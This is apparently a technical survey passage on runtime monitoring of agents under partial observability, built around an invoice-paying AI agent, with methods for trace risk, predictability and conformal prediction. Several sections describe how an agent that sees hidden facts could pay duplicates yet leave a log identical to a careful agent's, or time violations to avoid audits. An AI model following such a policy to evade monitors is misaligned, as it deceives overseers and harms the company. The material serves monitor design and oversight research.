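Sometimes the log shows that something happened but not the amount. A monitor can calculate with a range in place of the missing number, but *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez, 2022) shows that this discards useful information. In the paper's example, the last three readings of a computer's load must not total more than 15. The first reading is missing but lies between 1 and 5, and the next three are 4, 5 and 7.

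With ranges, the total after the third reading is between 10 and 14. To update it, the monitor adds 7 and subtracts the first reading, which is again between 1 and 5. This gives a total between 12 and 20, so the verdict is "unknown". Kallwies and colleagues instead call the missing reading x and keep the formula. The new total is x + 4 + 5 + 7 − x = 16, which is certainly a violation. An overseer could use the same method when a payment's amount is missing and the bank later reverses the payment, since the unknown amount cancels.

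However, formulas get longer as more values go missing. The monitor can replace two missing numbers that only ever appear as a sum with one unknown. Simplifications like this let it keep full precision in a fixed amount of memory if the rule involves only yes-or-no facts or only linear arithmetic. Kallwies and colleagues show that this is impossible in general when a rule combines the two, for instance by comparing sums. In those cases, their monitor replaces some exact relations with ranges, so it may return "unknown" more often but still never returns a false result.

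They also tested the method on data from car emissions tests. The monitor gave the correct answer even when 20% of the readings were uncertain by up to 7%, though calculating with ranges did equally well on the final verdict. When some readings were missing, neither method could reach a verdict without further assumptions. Given assumptions, for example that speed changes little between readings, the monitor could correctly confirm that a test drive was valid with up to 4% of readings missing.

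A false constraint affects only some verdicts. In the load example, if the missing reading was 8, the total after the third reading was 17, and the monitor was wrong to report that the limit held. Its verdict of a violation after the fourth reading is still correct, because x cancels out whatever its value.

### Inferring unseen actions from their effects

An overseer who misses an action may still see its effects. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado and Such, 2015) uses this to monitor norms, which are rules about which actions are forbidden or required. In the paper's example, three robots move between offices, and no robot may enter an office while another is in it. Cameras cover only some of the corridors.

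Robot 1 starts in office A, robot 2 in D and robot 3 in E. In the first step, a camera records robot 1 moving from A to B, and no camera records the others. In the second step, a camera records robot 3 leaving A. Robot 3 must therefore have moved from E to A in the first step, while robot 1 still counted as occupying A, so robot 3 broke the rule against entering an occupied office. Robot 2 could only have moved from D to A or E. Both counted as occupied, so it also broke the rule, although the monitor can't determine which office it entered.

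The full method lists every combination of unseen actions that fits the situation before and after them, and keeps only the actions that appear in every combination. This takes exponential time. A faster version lists each robot's possible actions separately and accepts an action if it is the only one on the list. In simulated buildings with up to 500 offices and cameras on 40% of the corridors, a monitor that used only the recorded moves detected 31% of violations. The faster method detected 52%. It identified the forbidden move for 40% of violations, and for another 12% it established only that the robot must have made a forbidden move.

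When some actions remain unknown, the monitor can prove that an agent took a forbidden or required action, but not that it didn't. Criado and Such therefore let the monitor conclude that an agent complied with a prohibition only when the monitor knows what every agent did.

The method assumes that each action has fixed effects and that nothing except the agents' actions changes the situation. The example also requires every robot to move at every step. If robots could stand still, robot 2 might have stayed in D, and the monitor could accuse it falsely. Similarly, if a held invoice later appears as paid on the bank statement, the overseer can conclude that the agent released it only if no one else, such as a clerk, can release held invoices.

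### Rules that no finite trace can settle

For some rules, waiting for more evidence is pointless even if the overseer sees every action. "Never pay a duplicate" is a safety property, which the overseer can see broken but can never confirm while the agent is running. "Eventually send the monthly report" is a co-safety property, which the overseer can confirm once the report arrives but, without a deadline, can never declare broken. The overseer can neither confirm "Keep rechecking the held invoices forever" nor declare it broken, because an agent that hasn't rechecked them for a year may start tomorrow, and one that has rechecked them every day may stop.

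Bollig calls a rule monitorable if every trace has a continuation that leads to a definite verdict. This is a weak requirement. "Never pay a duplicate" is monitorable for an overseer who sees everything, but if the agent always follows the rule, the verdict stays "unknown".

Whether a rule is monitorable also depends on the log and the model. If the agent is still running, the rule about duplicates isn't monitorable from the original log. Adding credit notes to the log makes it monitorable, because a credit note that proves a violation could always arrive. Rewriting the rule can also help. For example, an overseer can see violations of "Recheck every held invoice within seven days."

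Designers usually avoid rules that aren't monitorable, but Ferrando and Cardoso argue that some are still worth monitoring. In their example, a rover inspects a nuclear facility. If it measures high radiation, it must eventually go to a decontamination area. If it measures medium radiation, it must keep inspecting the tanks forever. A monitor can settle the high-radiation case as soon as the rover goes to the decontamination area, but it can never settle the medium-radiation one.

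Their monitor therefore has an extra output, "give up", which means that no continuation can lead to a definite verdict. After the monitor is built, a program checks whether each state that outputs "unknown" has a path to "violated" or "satisfied". If a state has no such path, the program changes its output to "give up". This check takes polynomial time in the size of the monitor.

Giving up frees computing power, which was the paper's main motivation, and it also helps an overseer decide what to do next. After the outage in the credit-note feed, the list "clean, note received" will never get shorter, however long the overseer waits, so someone has to phone the supplier. On day 2 of the original trace, by contrast, the sensible response to "unknown" was to wait.

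### Monitoring an agent that nobody can model

All these methods need a model, and nobody has a faithful model of how a language-model agent makes its choices. But the model can leave those choices open, as in the diagnosability check. In the three-invoice example, the monitor gets its verdicts from the supplier's behaviour. Bollig uses the term "gray box" for a model that leaves unknown behaviour open.

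A designer can often describe an agent's permissions and surroundings much better than they can describe the agent itself. For example, the payment software may reject any transfer above €5,000 without an approval code, and the bank may report every transfer the next morning. The designer can include these facts in the model and assume that the agent may do anything else its tools allow. If the model allows too much, the refinement result guarantees that the only effects are more "unknown" verdicts and fewer detected contradictions.

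Assumptions about the agent's habits are riskier than assumptions about its permissions. Cimatti and colleagues note that assumptions can come from design documents or from data on the system in operation. Such data might show that the agent held every invoice above €3,000 last year, but nothing forces the agent to keep doing so, and a new version of the language model might behave differently. For an agent that browses the open web, a designer may find few reliable facts, so a cautious monitor will often return "unknown".

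The monitor can also check its model against events as they happen. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, do this for machines such as aircraft and trains. They note that some designers deliberately use a permissive model around a machine-learning component and then must check that the component stays within it. Their monitor checks whether the model could have produced the latest measurements, allowing for sensor error. If it couldn't, a simpler backup controller takes over.

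Such a check can miss gradual changes. In one of their examples, an aircraft measures another aircraft's speed, which the model treats as constant. Each measurement can be off by up to 0.1, so two measurements of the same speed can differ by up to 0.2. A monitor that compares each measurement only with the previous one will accept a slow drift as long as no jump exceeds 0.2. A monitor that uses all past measurements to narrow down the true speed can detect the drift sooner. Both monitors rely on sensors that stay within their stated error.

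The backup also has to act in time. Mitsch and Platzer prove that it can keep the system safe if it replaces a bad control decision before that decision takes effect. For the invoice agent, the payment software would have to keep each transfer pending until the monitor has checked it against the model. A contradiction that appears only in the next morning's bank report comes too late to stop the transfer.

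## Estimating risk when the agent's choices depend on hidden facts

With the original invoice log, the verdict is "unknown" whether the agent makes one payment or a thousand in a row. But one invoice in ten is a duplicate, so a thousand consecutive payments would almost certainly include some duplicates. A monitor can take this into account only if it assigns probabilities to the hidden states instead of just listing them.

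### Updating a belief

A belief is a probability distribution over the hidden states, given the trace. It is easiest to compute in a hidden Markov model, where the system moves between hidden states with fixed probabilities and each state produces an observation. When a new observation arrives, the monitor does the following:

1. For each state, add up the probability of arriving there from every state in the old belief.
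2. Multiply the result by the probability that this state would produce the new observation.
3. Divide all the results by their total, so that they add up to 1.

In an example from *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (van der Maas and Junges, 2025), a car is on a dry road, on ice or off the road. The sensor reads "dry" on a dry road and "icy" in the other two states. From a dry road, the car moves onto ice with probability 0.9 and off the road with probability 0.1. From ice, it moves to a dry road with probability 0.5, stays on ice with probability 0.25 and leaves the road with probability 0.25. A car that has left the road stays off it.

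Suppose the sensor reads "dry, icy, icy". After the second reading, the belief is 0.9 for ice and 0.1 for off the road. For the third reading, the monitor calculates:

- ice: 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225
- off the road: 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.325

The total is 0.55, so the new belief is 41% for ice and 59% for off the road.

The designer gives each state a number for how bad it is, called the state risk. To turn a belief into a risk, the monitor multiplies each state's probability by its state risk and adds up the results. If being off the road counts as 1 and the other states as 0, the risk here is 59%. The state risk can also be a sum of money, such as €2,000 for a duplicate payment.

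### The same log under different policies

The update needs a probability for every move, and an agent that makes choices doesn't come with such probabilities. Suppose the invoice agent pays duplicates with probability a and genuine invoices with probability b. Of every 1,000 invoices, 100 are duplicates and 900 are genuine, so on average it pays 100a duplicates and 900b genuine invoices. The share of its payments that are duplicates is therefore

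0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9b)

| Agent | a | b | Invoices paid | Share of payments that are duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful: holds every duplicate | 0 | 1 | 90% | 0% |
| Pays everything | 1 | 1 | 100% | 10% |
| Pays nine in ten at random | 0.9 | 0.9 | 90% | 10% |
| Pays all duplicates and eight in nine genuine invoices | 1 | 8/9 | 90% | 11.1% |
| Pays only duplicates | 1 | 0 | 10% | 100% |

If the agent ignores whether an invoice is a duplicate, a and b are equal and cancel out, which leaves the base rate of 10%. A designer who treats 10% as a neutral estimate is therefore assuming that the agent doesn't use the information the overseer lacks. If the agent does use it, the risk when the overseer sees the word "paid" could be anything from 0 to 100%.

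### Trace risk

In *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes*, Junges, Torfah and Seshia (2021) handle this by calculating the risk under the worst possible policy. In their main example, an aircraft is about to land while a maintenance vehicle moves near the runway. The aircraft's perception system reports the vehicle's position with known error rates, but there may be too little data to assign probabilities to the vehicle's movements.

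They therefore use a Markov decision process, a model in which some moves have probabilities and others are open choices. A policy fills in the choices (the paper calls it a scheduler). Once the policy is fixed, every run has a probability, and the monitor can calculate an expected state risk as before. The trace risk is the highest value that any policy can give:

R(τ) = sup over σ of Σ Pr_σ(π | τ) · r(last state of π)

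The symbols read as follows:

- τ: the trace so far,
- σ: a policy,
- π: a run of the same length as the trace, with the sum taken over all such runs,
- Pr_σ(π | τ): the probability of that run under the policy, given the trace,
- r: the state risk,
- sup: the supremum, which here is simply the maximum.

The monitoring problem is to decide whether the trace risk R(τ) exceeds a chosen threshold. For the invoice log, if the state risk is 1 when the agent has just paid a duplicate, the trace risk is 1 after "paid" and 0 after "held".

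In this definition, a policy chooses each action based on the complete run so far, including the hidden states. Junges and colleagues want to cover every way the vehicle might move, and they don't discuss agents that know more than their overseers. Applying the formula to such agents is an interpretation, but the definition fits because a policy may treat duplicates and genuine invoices differently even though the log doesn't distinguish them. An agent that sees only some of the hidden facts has fewer policies available, so the trace risk is still an upper bound for it. The bound is valid only if the model includes all the agent's options and has the correct probabilities.

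The formula takes the maximum separately for each trace. The policy that makes one trace most dangerous may be harmless on another, so there may be no single agent that is as dangerous on every trace as the formula suggests. The formula also doesn't account for how unlikely a policy is to produce the trace. An agent that pays only duplicates has a 0.1⁴⁴ probability of paying 44 invoices in a row, but the trace risk after 44 payments is still 100%.

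The worst policy for a trace can be simple. Junges and colleagues prove that some policy without randomness always reaches the maximum risk, using only the current hidden state and the number of steps so far. In the invoice example, "pay everything up to invoice 43, then pay invoice 44 only if it is a duplicate" is such a policy. It produces 44 payments in a row with probability 0.1, and when it does, the last payment is certainly a duplicate.

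### Why tracking beliefs can become infeasible

Updating an estimate after every observation is called filtering. In a hidden Markov model, the monitor stores a single belief. In a model with choices but no probabilities, it stores a list of possible states, as in the previous section. When the model has both choices and probabilities, different policies lead to different beliefs, so the monitor has to store a set of beliefs.

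The monitor can leave out any belief that is a weighted average of others, because its risk can't be higher than the highest risk among them. The remaining beliefs are the corners of a geometric shape. There are always finitely many corners, but Junges and colleagues construct models with 2n + 1 states that have 2ⁿ of them.

A version of that construction with invoices shows why. Suppose the agent opens the file of one of 20 suppliers, each with equal probability, and the log doesn't show which. For each supplier, the agent can take either of two actions, which lead to different hidden states but leave the same log line. A policy must specify an action for each supplier, so there are 2²⁰ combinations, and each gives a different belief. The model has only 41 states, but the monitor has to store about a million beliefs.

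A monitor that deletes the beliefs with the lowest risk can later underestimate the risk. Junges and colleagues prove that in some models any of the 2ⁿ beliefs, including a deleted one, can become the riskiest, depending on what the monitor observes next. Rounding small probabilities down to zero is also unsafe. In one of their examples, the monitor drops a state with a probability of 1/4, and the next observation is possible only from that state, so the monitor would treat the trace it has just observed as impossible.

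### Computing the worst case for one trace

To avoid storing beliefs, Junges and colleagues turn the question about a trace into an ordinary question about reaching a state:

1. Copy the model once for each step of the trace, so that every state also records the step number.
2. Add two end states, "bad" and "fine". After the last step, each state leads to "bad" with a probability equal to its state risk, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and otherwise to "fine".
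3. Whenever a run would produce an observation that differs from the trace, send it back to the start.
4. Find the highest probability of reaching "bad" that any policy can achieve.

The restarts have the same effect as discarding every run that doesn't match the trace. Let x be the probability of eventually reaching "bad" from the start. A run reaches "bad" either by matching the trace and ending badly, or by failing to match, restarting and reaching it later. This gives

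x = P(match and bad) + P(no match) · x

and therefore x = P(match and bad) / P(match), which is the probability of "bad" given the trace. For one invoice with the log "paid" and an agent that pays only duplicates, x = 0.1 + 0.9x, so x = 1.

Step 4 is a standard problem that linear programming solves in polynomial time. The method avoids the exponential growth because it looks for the worst policy for one trace and one measure of risk, so it doesn't need to store beliefs for all possible continuations. But the copied model gets bigger with every log line.

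Junges and colleagues tested both methods on simulated aircraft and robots, using 50 random traces per model and allowing one second per observation. In an airport model with about 20,000 states, filtering didn't finish any 100-step trace in time, while the restart method finished all 50 500-step traces. In a model of robots that need to recharge, with about 90,000 states, filtering finished all 50 500-step traces and the restart method finished 46. In a third model, with 2,161 states, filtering finished one 500-step trace and the restart method finished 49. Model size is therefore a poor guide to which method will work. Filtering does well when few states fit the trace and the choices barely affect the belief.

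The restarts create loops, which common numerical methods handle badly. Češka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Computation of Conditional Probabilities in MDPs and Markov Chain Families*, found that with ordinary floating-point arithmetic the restart method gave wrong results on 171 of 318 test problems, counting relative errors above 0.1%. Their replacement needs no restarts. It takes a guess λ for the trace risk and asks whether any policy can make

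P(match and bad) − λ · P(match)

greater than zero. If so, the trace risk is higher than λ. For one paid invoice, the agent that pays only duplicates makes this 0.1 − 0.1λ, which is positive for every guess below 100%.

Halving the range of possible values about 20 times gives the trace risk to within one in a million. The copied model now has no loops, so the time for each guess is proportional to the model's size. In an airport model, the average time for a 250-step trace fell from 21.7 to 0.42 seconds, partly because of better preprocessing.

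### Monitors checked in advance

Some overseers need a monitor that does no probability calculations while the system runs. Van der Maas and Junges build one as a finite automaton whose states are each either alarm or quiet, then prove that it raises the alarm on the right traces.

The designer chooses two risk thresholds and a maximum trace length. The monitor must sound the alarm on every trace whose risk is above the upper threshold, but not on any trace whose risk is below the lower one. Either answer is acceptable in between. A learning algorithm builds the monitor as an automaton by checking whether the risk of particular traces is too high. A second program then searches all traces up to the maximum length for one that the candidate automaton gets wrong. The learning algorithm uses any such trace to correct the automaton, and the search is repeated. When no errors remain, the automaton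 is provably correct for traces up to that length.

The rule "sound the alarm when the last two readings are icy" is correct for the icy road with a single risk threshold of 25% and traces of up to three readings. For example, the risk is 10% after "dry, icy" and 59% after "dry, icy, icy".

The proof covered up to 10²² traces for some models, too many to test one at a time. It also caught errors that testing missed. Without the proof step, the learning algorithm tested each candidate on up to 100,000 random traces, and 6 of the 38 monitors it produced still missed alarms, though none gave false alarms.

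Checking such a monitor is coNP-complete, so probably no method is fast in every case. For the three-state road model, checking for false alarms took under a second with traces of up to 10 readings, but about 21 minutes with 25.

In this work, a missed alarm means that the monitor stays quiet on a trace whose calculated risk is too high. A monitor with no missed alarms can still overlook an accident. After "dry, icy", the correct monitor stays quiet even though one car in ten is already off the road. It sounds the alarm after "dry, icy, icy", when 41% of the cars are still on the road. The proof shows that the monitor assesses the evidence correctly, but that evidence may only weakly indicate whether a car has left the road.

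The proof also assumes a hidden Markov model with known probabilities and no open choices, so the designer would have to choose values for a and b before applying it to the invoice agent. If a monitor is proved correct for an agent that pays nine in ten invoices at random, the proof doesn't cover an agent that looks at the duplicate flag.

### The most that any test can achieve

The risk discussed so far concerns a single payment. An overseer may instead want to know what kind of agent is making the payments, for instance whether it is careful or pays everything. Any test on the log flags some set of traces. Its detection rate is the probability that the agent that pays everything produces a flagged trace, and its false-alarm rate is the probability that the careful agent does.

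The total variation distance between two trace distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of traces. No test's detection rate can therefore exceed its false-alarm rate by more than this distance. Kiefer and Sistla (2015) use the distance in *Distinguishing Hidden Markov Chains* to determine when a monitor can tell two hidden Markov models apart.

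Processing the log further, for instance with a language model, can't raise the limit. However the log is processed, the final alarm corresponds to a set of traces in the original log, and the limit already covers every such set. Adding randomness doesn't help either, because it only averages several tests.

For the two invoice agents, the best test is to sound the alarm if the agent has never held back an invoice. This always detects the agent that pays everything. The careful agent causes a false alarm only if all n of its invoices are genuine, which has probability 0.9ⁿ. The distance is therefore 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or 10% after one invoice, 65% after ten and 99% after 44.

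This 1% is the chance that a careful agent would pay all 44 invoices, not the chance that an agent that paid them all is careful. If only one agent in a thousand pays everything and the rest are careful, an agent that has made 44 payments in a row has only a 9% chance of being one that pays everything. The 1% also applies only to 44 invoices chosen in advance. An overseer who watches a long log for any streak of 44 payments will eventually see one from a careful agent, on average after about 1,000 invoices.

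Kiefer and Sistla prove that a monitor can use a single log to tell two models apart, with an arbitrarily small chance of error, if and only if the distance between the models' infinite traces is 1. In that case, the chance of error falls exponentially with the length of the log. For the invoice agents, every 22 additional invoices make a false alarm about ten times less likely.

The distance can also stay between 0 and 1 however long the log gets. Suppose an agent pays all of its first ten invoices and is careful from then on. Its distance from an agent that is always careful is 0.65 after ten invoices, and later log lines don't increase it. An overseer with many logs, each from a fresh start of the same agent, could still detect the difference by counting how often the first ten lines all read "paid".

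If two policies have equal trace distributions, the distance is zero. Every test then has a detection rate equal to its false-alarm rate, and more logs don't help. For example, the careful invoice agent and the agent that pays all duplicates and eight in nine genuine invoices both pay 90% of invoices. If each decides every invoice independently, their trace distributions are equal. Yet 11.1% of the second agent's payments are duplicates, while the careful agent pays none.

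More generally, if the agent pays duplicates with probability a and genuine invoices with probability b, a long-run payment rate of 0.9 means that 0.1a + 0.9b = 0.9. Any a from 0 to 1 satisfies this if b = 1 − a/9. Duplicates then make up a/9 of payments, so the same log is consistent with any duplicate share from 0 to 11.1%.

The probability that the agent has ever broken the rule has a much wider range. After 44 payments, the probability that at least one was a duplicate is 0 for the careful agent and 99.4% for the agent with a share of 11.1%.

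A designer with two particular policies in mind can check whether an overseer could ever tell them apart from the log. *On the Total Variation Distance of Labelled Markov Chains* (2014) gives a polynomial-time test for whether both policies produce the same distribution of logs, and Kiefer and Sistla give one for whether a single log is enough to tell the policies apart. It is harder to find out whether there is a policy that would make two different starting situations, such as a batch with duplicates and a batch without, look the same in the log. For policies that depend only on the current state, *Comparing Labelled Markov Decision Processes* (2020) shows that this is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers.

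### Is the worst case too pessimistic to use?

An alarm based on trace risk would sound after every payment in the original log, since the trace risk is always 100%, so an overseer would learn nothing from it. The calculation is correct, but it assumes a policy of paying only duplicates, and there may be nobody who believes the agent follows that policy.

Researchers in computer security faced a similar problem with policies that see too much. In an example from *Making Random Choices Invisible to the Scheduler* (Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2007), a private coin flip determines whether a program accepts 0 or 1, and a policy chooses which number to send it. If the policy sends the number before the flip, the program accepts it with probability 1/2. If the flip comes first and the policy can see the result, it can always send the right number, so the maximum probability of acceptance rises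 to 1. Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi conclude that the model should limit what the policy sees.

This remedy works for facts that the real agent can't see either. Suppose a clerk audits a random tenth of all payments. If the model selects the payments before the agent acts and lets the policy see the selection, the worst policy pays duplicates only when no audit is coming, and the audits never find one. If the model selects them after the agent pays, each duplicate has a 10% chance of being found, and the chance that ten duplicates all escape is only 35%. The model should follow the order of events in the company. The remedy doesn't apply to the duplicate flag, because the real agent sees it.

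#### Restricting the policies

A designer can require policies to act the same way in states that the agent can't tell apart. In a small example from Češka and colleagues, this requirement lowers the worst-case probability from 2/3 to 5/9. Finding the worst policy under such restrictions is NP-hard, although their program solved one monitoring problem with about 10¹² permitted policies in under a minute.

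For the invoice agent, this restriction would make a and b equal and lower the risk to 10%. But the restriction would be justified only if the agent couldn't see which invoices were duplicates, in which case it couldn't hold them either.

Data can also narrow the range of policies. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, learn an interval for each probability from simulated runs in which the hidden states are visible. Their monitor then reports the highest risk possible within those intervals. In a simulation of two robots, monitors that used a single estimate for each probability underestimated the risk on almost half of the traces, usually by a little, while the monitor with intervals almost never did. The difference was larger in a model with rarely visited states, where the single estimates sometimes made a high risk look low.

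For the invoice agent, someone would need to check a sample of past invoices by hand. If the sample supports a value of at most 5% for a and at least 90% for b, the worst-case share of duplicates falls to 0.6%. This relies on the agent continuing to behave as it did in the sample and on the model including every relevant fact. When Skurka and colleagues withheld part of the state from the learner in a simulated board game, even the monitor with intervals underestimated some risks.

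#### Using long-run rates

The payment rate rules out the most extreme policies without any hand-checked sample. An agent that pays only duplicates would pay 10% of invoices, so it can't be responsible for a log with a payment rate of 90%. The rate limits the share of duplicates as follows:

| Invoices paid | Possible share of payments that are duplicates |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0–100% |
| 50% | 0–20% |
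| 90% | 0–11.1% |
| 95% | 5.3–10.5% |
| 100% | 10% |

Above 90%, the rate itself shows that the agent pays duplicates, because there aren't enough genuine invoices to account for all the payments.

These limits apply to averages, so they don't lower the worst-case risk of a particular payment. The agent could stay within them while being careful for most of the year and paying only duplicates on one day in December. Estimating them also requires a long log and a reliable base rate. After 1,000 invoices, the observed payment rate of an agent that pays 90% of invoices typically differs from 90% by about one percentage point. If 15% of invoices were duplicates instead of 10%, a payment rate of 90% would mean that at least 5.6% of payments were duplicates.

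#### Adding a sensor

Suppose a separate program flags suspected duplicates in the log and is wrong 5% of the time. This doesn't lower the trace risk, even when a payment isn't flagged. An agent that pays only duplicates will sometimes pay one that the program missed, so the worst case is still 100%. Only a sensor that never misses a duplicate would lower the risk.

The flag does help with long-run rates. It appears on 5% of the careful agent's payments, always by mistake, and on 15% of payments by the agent that pays all duplicates and eight in nine genuine invoices. The two logs are therefore no longer statistically identical, and an overseer with a long enough log can tell the agents apart.

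This method works only if the agent can't see the flag before it decides. Of every 1,000 invoices, the careful agent pays 900 genuine ones, 45 of which are flagged. An agent that sees the flag can replace those 45 with flagged duplicates. It can also pay the 5 duplicates that the program missed, in place of 5 unflagged genuine invoices. Its log then looks exactly like the careful agent's, but 50 of its 900 payments, or 5.6%, are duplicates.

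## Predicting a violation from an incomplete view

A credit note reveals a duplicate payment only after the money has left the account. A predictive monitor estimates whether a violation is coming while someone can still prevent it. This requires information about which hidden states fit the trace, along with either what can follow from each state or how likely each continuation is.

### Knowing that a violation is coming

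The strictest kind of prediction requires certainty that a violation will occur. In *Predictability of event occurrences in partially-observed discrete-event systems*, Genc and Lafortune (2009) gave it a definition and a test, which Miao, Jančar and colleagues restate in *Weak Prognosability of Discrete Event Systems*. A system is predictable if, for some fixed number N, every violation is preceded by a point at which every run that fits the observed trace either already contains a violation or will contain one within N steps. *A Unified Framework for Verification of Observational Properties for Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (2022) expresses this by requiring an alarm to sound before every violation, and only when a violation is inevitable.

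Suppose the invoice agent schedules its payments and the bank carries out each one three days later. The agent can't withdraw a scheduled payment. The log shows which purchase order each payment belongs to, and the company owes only one payment per order. When a second payment for the same order appears in the log, the overseer knows that a duplicate payment will leave the account in three days. (The model has to leave out the overseer's own power to stop the payment, or no violation would ever be inevitable.)

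Every predictable system is also diagnosable, because an overseer who has received the warning only needs to wait N steps, after which every run that fits the trace contains a violation. The converse is false, since an overseer whose log shows only payments, holds and credit notes detects every duplicate within 30 days but gets no warning before the agent pays it.

The test again looks for two runs with the same trace. *Predictability of Event Occurrences in Timed Systems* (Cassez and Grastien, 2013) requires a predictor to warn on any trace from a run in which a violation is about to happen, and to stay silent on any trace from a run that could continue forever without one. If both kinds of run can produce the same trace, no predictor exists. *Interval Predictability in Discrete Event Systems* (2015) gives an algorithm that runs in time proportional to the square of the model's size and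 also finds how early the warning comes and how long the violation can take to follow.

An observer can sometimes predict a fault from a missing event. In an example from Cassez and Grastien, clean runs show the signal a and then b, while faulty runs show a, then c, then the fault. Without a clock, the observer can't predict the fault until c, the event just before it. A clock allows an earlier prediction, because b always comes within the first two time units of a clean run. If b hasn't appeared by then, the fault is certain and still at least three time units away.

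Bollig lists three candidate formulas for prediction D steps ahead. Here F means "now or at some later step" and F^≤D means "now or within D steps":

- G(X^D e → K X^D e): if a violation will happen in exactly D steps, the overseer knows that it will happen at that step.
- G(F^≤D e → K F^≤D e): if a violation will happen within D steps, the overseer knows that it will happen within D steps.
- G(X^D e → K F e): if a violation will happen in exactly D steps, the overseer knows that one is coming, but perhaps not when.

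Bollig leaves the choice between them to the reader. An overseer who can freeze the account without disrupting other payments needs to know only that a violation is coming. If a freeze would also delay wages and genuine bills, the overseer needs to know the date of the violation too. A computer can check each formula in polynomial time.

All of these definitions require warning of every violation. Miao and colleagues study a weaker property, which requires only that some violation is predictable. For example, a company might be able to predict duplicates among scheduled bank transfers but not among card payments. The weaker property is harder to check than full predictability. Checking it is PSPACE-complete, for the same reason that checking opacity is.

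A monitor that considers all possible continuations predicts violations as part of its ordinary verdicts. Researchers call this predictive semantics. Once the agent schedules a duplicate payment, every continuation in the model breaks the rule, so the verdict is already "violated". A monitor without a model of the bank would have to wait until the payment went out, because it could not rule out a cancellation.

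### Choices the agent hasn't made yet

In the example, the overseer can be certain because the bank's procedure gives the agent no way to undo the payment. Suppose instead that the agent can withdraw a scheduled payment until the last evening. Then for every run in which it lets the duplicate go through, there is another with the same trace so far in which it withdraws the payment. The predictor therefore must not report a violation until the withdrawal deadline has passed.

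More information about the present wouldn't solve this. As long as the model allows the agent not to pay, even an overseer who saw the duplicate flag and every file the agent opened couldn't be certain that it would. The overseer can be certain only about the consequences of choices the agent has already made.

A designer can create such certainty by restricting the agent, for example by abolishing instant payments. *On Prediction-Based Properties of Discrete-Event Systems* (2025) studies how to design a controller that restricts a system so that faults become predictable in time. The problem is circular because whether a fault is avoidable now depends on what the controller will forbid later, which the designer hasn't decided yet. Miao and colleagues cite a proof that this design problem is EXPTIME-complete, so no polynomial-time method can solve it in general.

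If the agent remains free to choose, a monitor can still check whether a violation is reachable, meaning possible within a certain number of steps. For the invoice agent, a violation is almost always reachable, because another duplicate could arrive tomorrow and the agent could pay it. The check is more useful for a machine with a fixed control program, which may be able to reach an unsafe state from some positions but not from others.

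The monitor can also estimate how likely a violation is, but this requires assumptions about the agent's policy. Over the next ten invoices, the careful agent has no chance of paying a duplicate, while an agent that pays everything has a 65% chance of paying at least one. No policy can exceed 65%, because there is a 35% chance that none of the ten invoices is a duplicate. This worst case is lower than the trace risk after a payment, which is 100%.

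### Predicting from noisy measurements

In *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability*, Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2021) train neural networks to predict whether a machine with a fixed control program will reach an unsafe state within a set time. The machines are deterministic, so each state has only one future, and a simulation from that state gives the correct answer. At runtime, the monitor gets only a short sequence of noisy, incomplete measurements.

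The researchers compare two designs. In the end-to-end design, one network classifies the measurements directly as "safe" or "unsafe". In the two-step design, one network reconstructs the hidden states from the measurements, and a second classifies the reconstruction. The second network would normally be trained on perfect states, so the researchers finish by training both together, which lets the second adapt to the first one's mistakes.

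Each network learned from 50,000 simulated sequences. The table gives the accuracy on 10,000 new ones for four of the six systems.

| System | What the monitor measures | End-to-end | Two-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum on a cart | its energy | 96.3% | 98.4% |
| Three water tanks | all three water levels | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Enzyme reactions | six of seven variables | 98.9% | 99.2% |
| Helicopter with 28 variables | altitude | 99.6% | 99.8% |

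In the enzyme system, the safety rule concerns the one variable that the monitor doesn't measure. The prediction works because that variable affects the others in a fixed way, so its value can be inferred from their recent history.

The two-step design had an advantage because it was trained on the true hidden states as well as the correct answers. For an AI agent, someone would have to record those states for thousands of runs. The two-step design also lost its advantage in a more realistic test, where the sequences came from overlapping stretches of the same long runs. The end-to-end design was more accurate on four of the six systems in that test, and accuracy on the pendulum fell to 94% for the end-to-end design and 91% for the two-step one.

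### Calibrating and rejecting predictions

A network's output of 0.8 for "safe" doesn't mean that 80% of such cases are safe. Conformal prediction replaces these raw numbers with a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95%. It works with any predictor:

1. Set aside some cases with known answers that the network didn't see in training. These are the calibration cases.
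2. Give each case a score: 1 minus the network's output for the correct answer. A high score means that the network did badly.
3. Choose the error level, and find the threshold score that goes with it.
4. For a new case, calculate the score that each possible answer would have if it were correct. Keep the answers whose scores don't exceed the threshold.

With 99 calibration cases and an error level of 5%, the threshold is the fifth largest score, because 5% of 99 + 1 is 5. Counting from the bottom, this is the 95th smallest. The new case's true answer also has a score, which makes 100 scores in total. If the new case comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds the threshold only if it is among the five largest, which has a probability of 5%. (This assumes no ties, which the full method breaks at random.)

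Suppose the threshold is 0.7, so the set includes every answer with an output of at least 0.3. If the network gives "safe" 0.8 and "unsafe" 0.2, the set contains only "safe". If it gives them 0.55 and 0.45, the set contains both, and the monitor should treat the case as undecided. With a threshold of 0.4, outputs of 0.55 and 0.45 would leave the set empty, which also means neither answer is trustworthy.

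In Cairoli and colleagues' experiments, which had a target of 95%, the sets contained the right answer in about 95–97% of new independent cases. The figure was still 93–96% on the overlapping sequences, where the mathematical guarantee doesn't apply.

However, the 95% is an average over all cases. If only one case in fifty is unsafe, a monitor that always answers "safe" is right 98% of the time and misses every violation. A later survey, *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2023), describes a variant that calibrates each answer separately, so that the error level also holds among the unsafe cases. The variant needs enough recorded violations to calibrate on, and an overseer may have very few.

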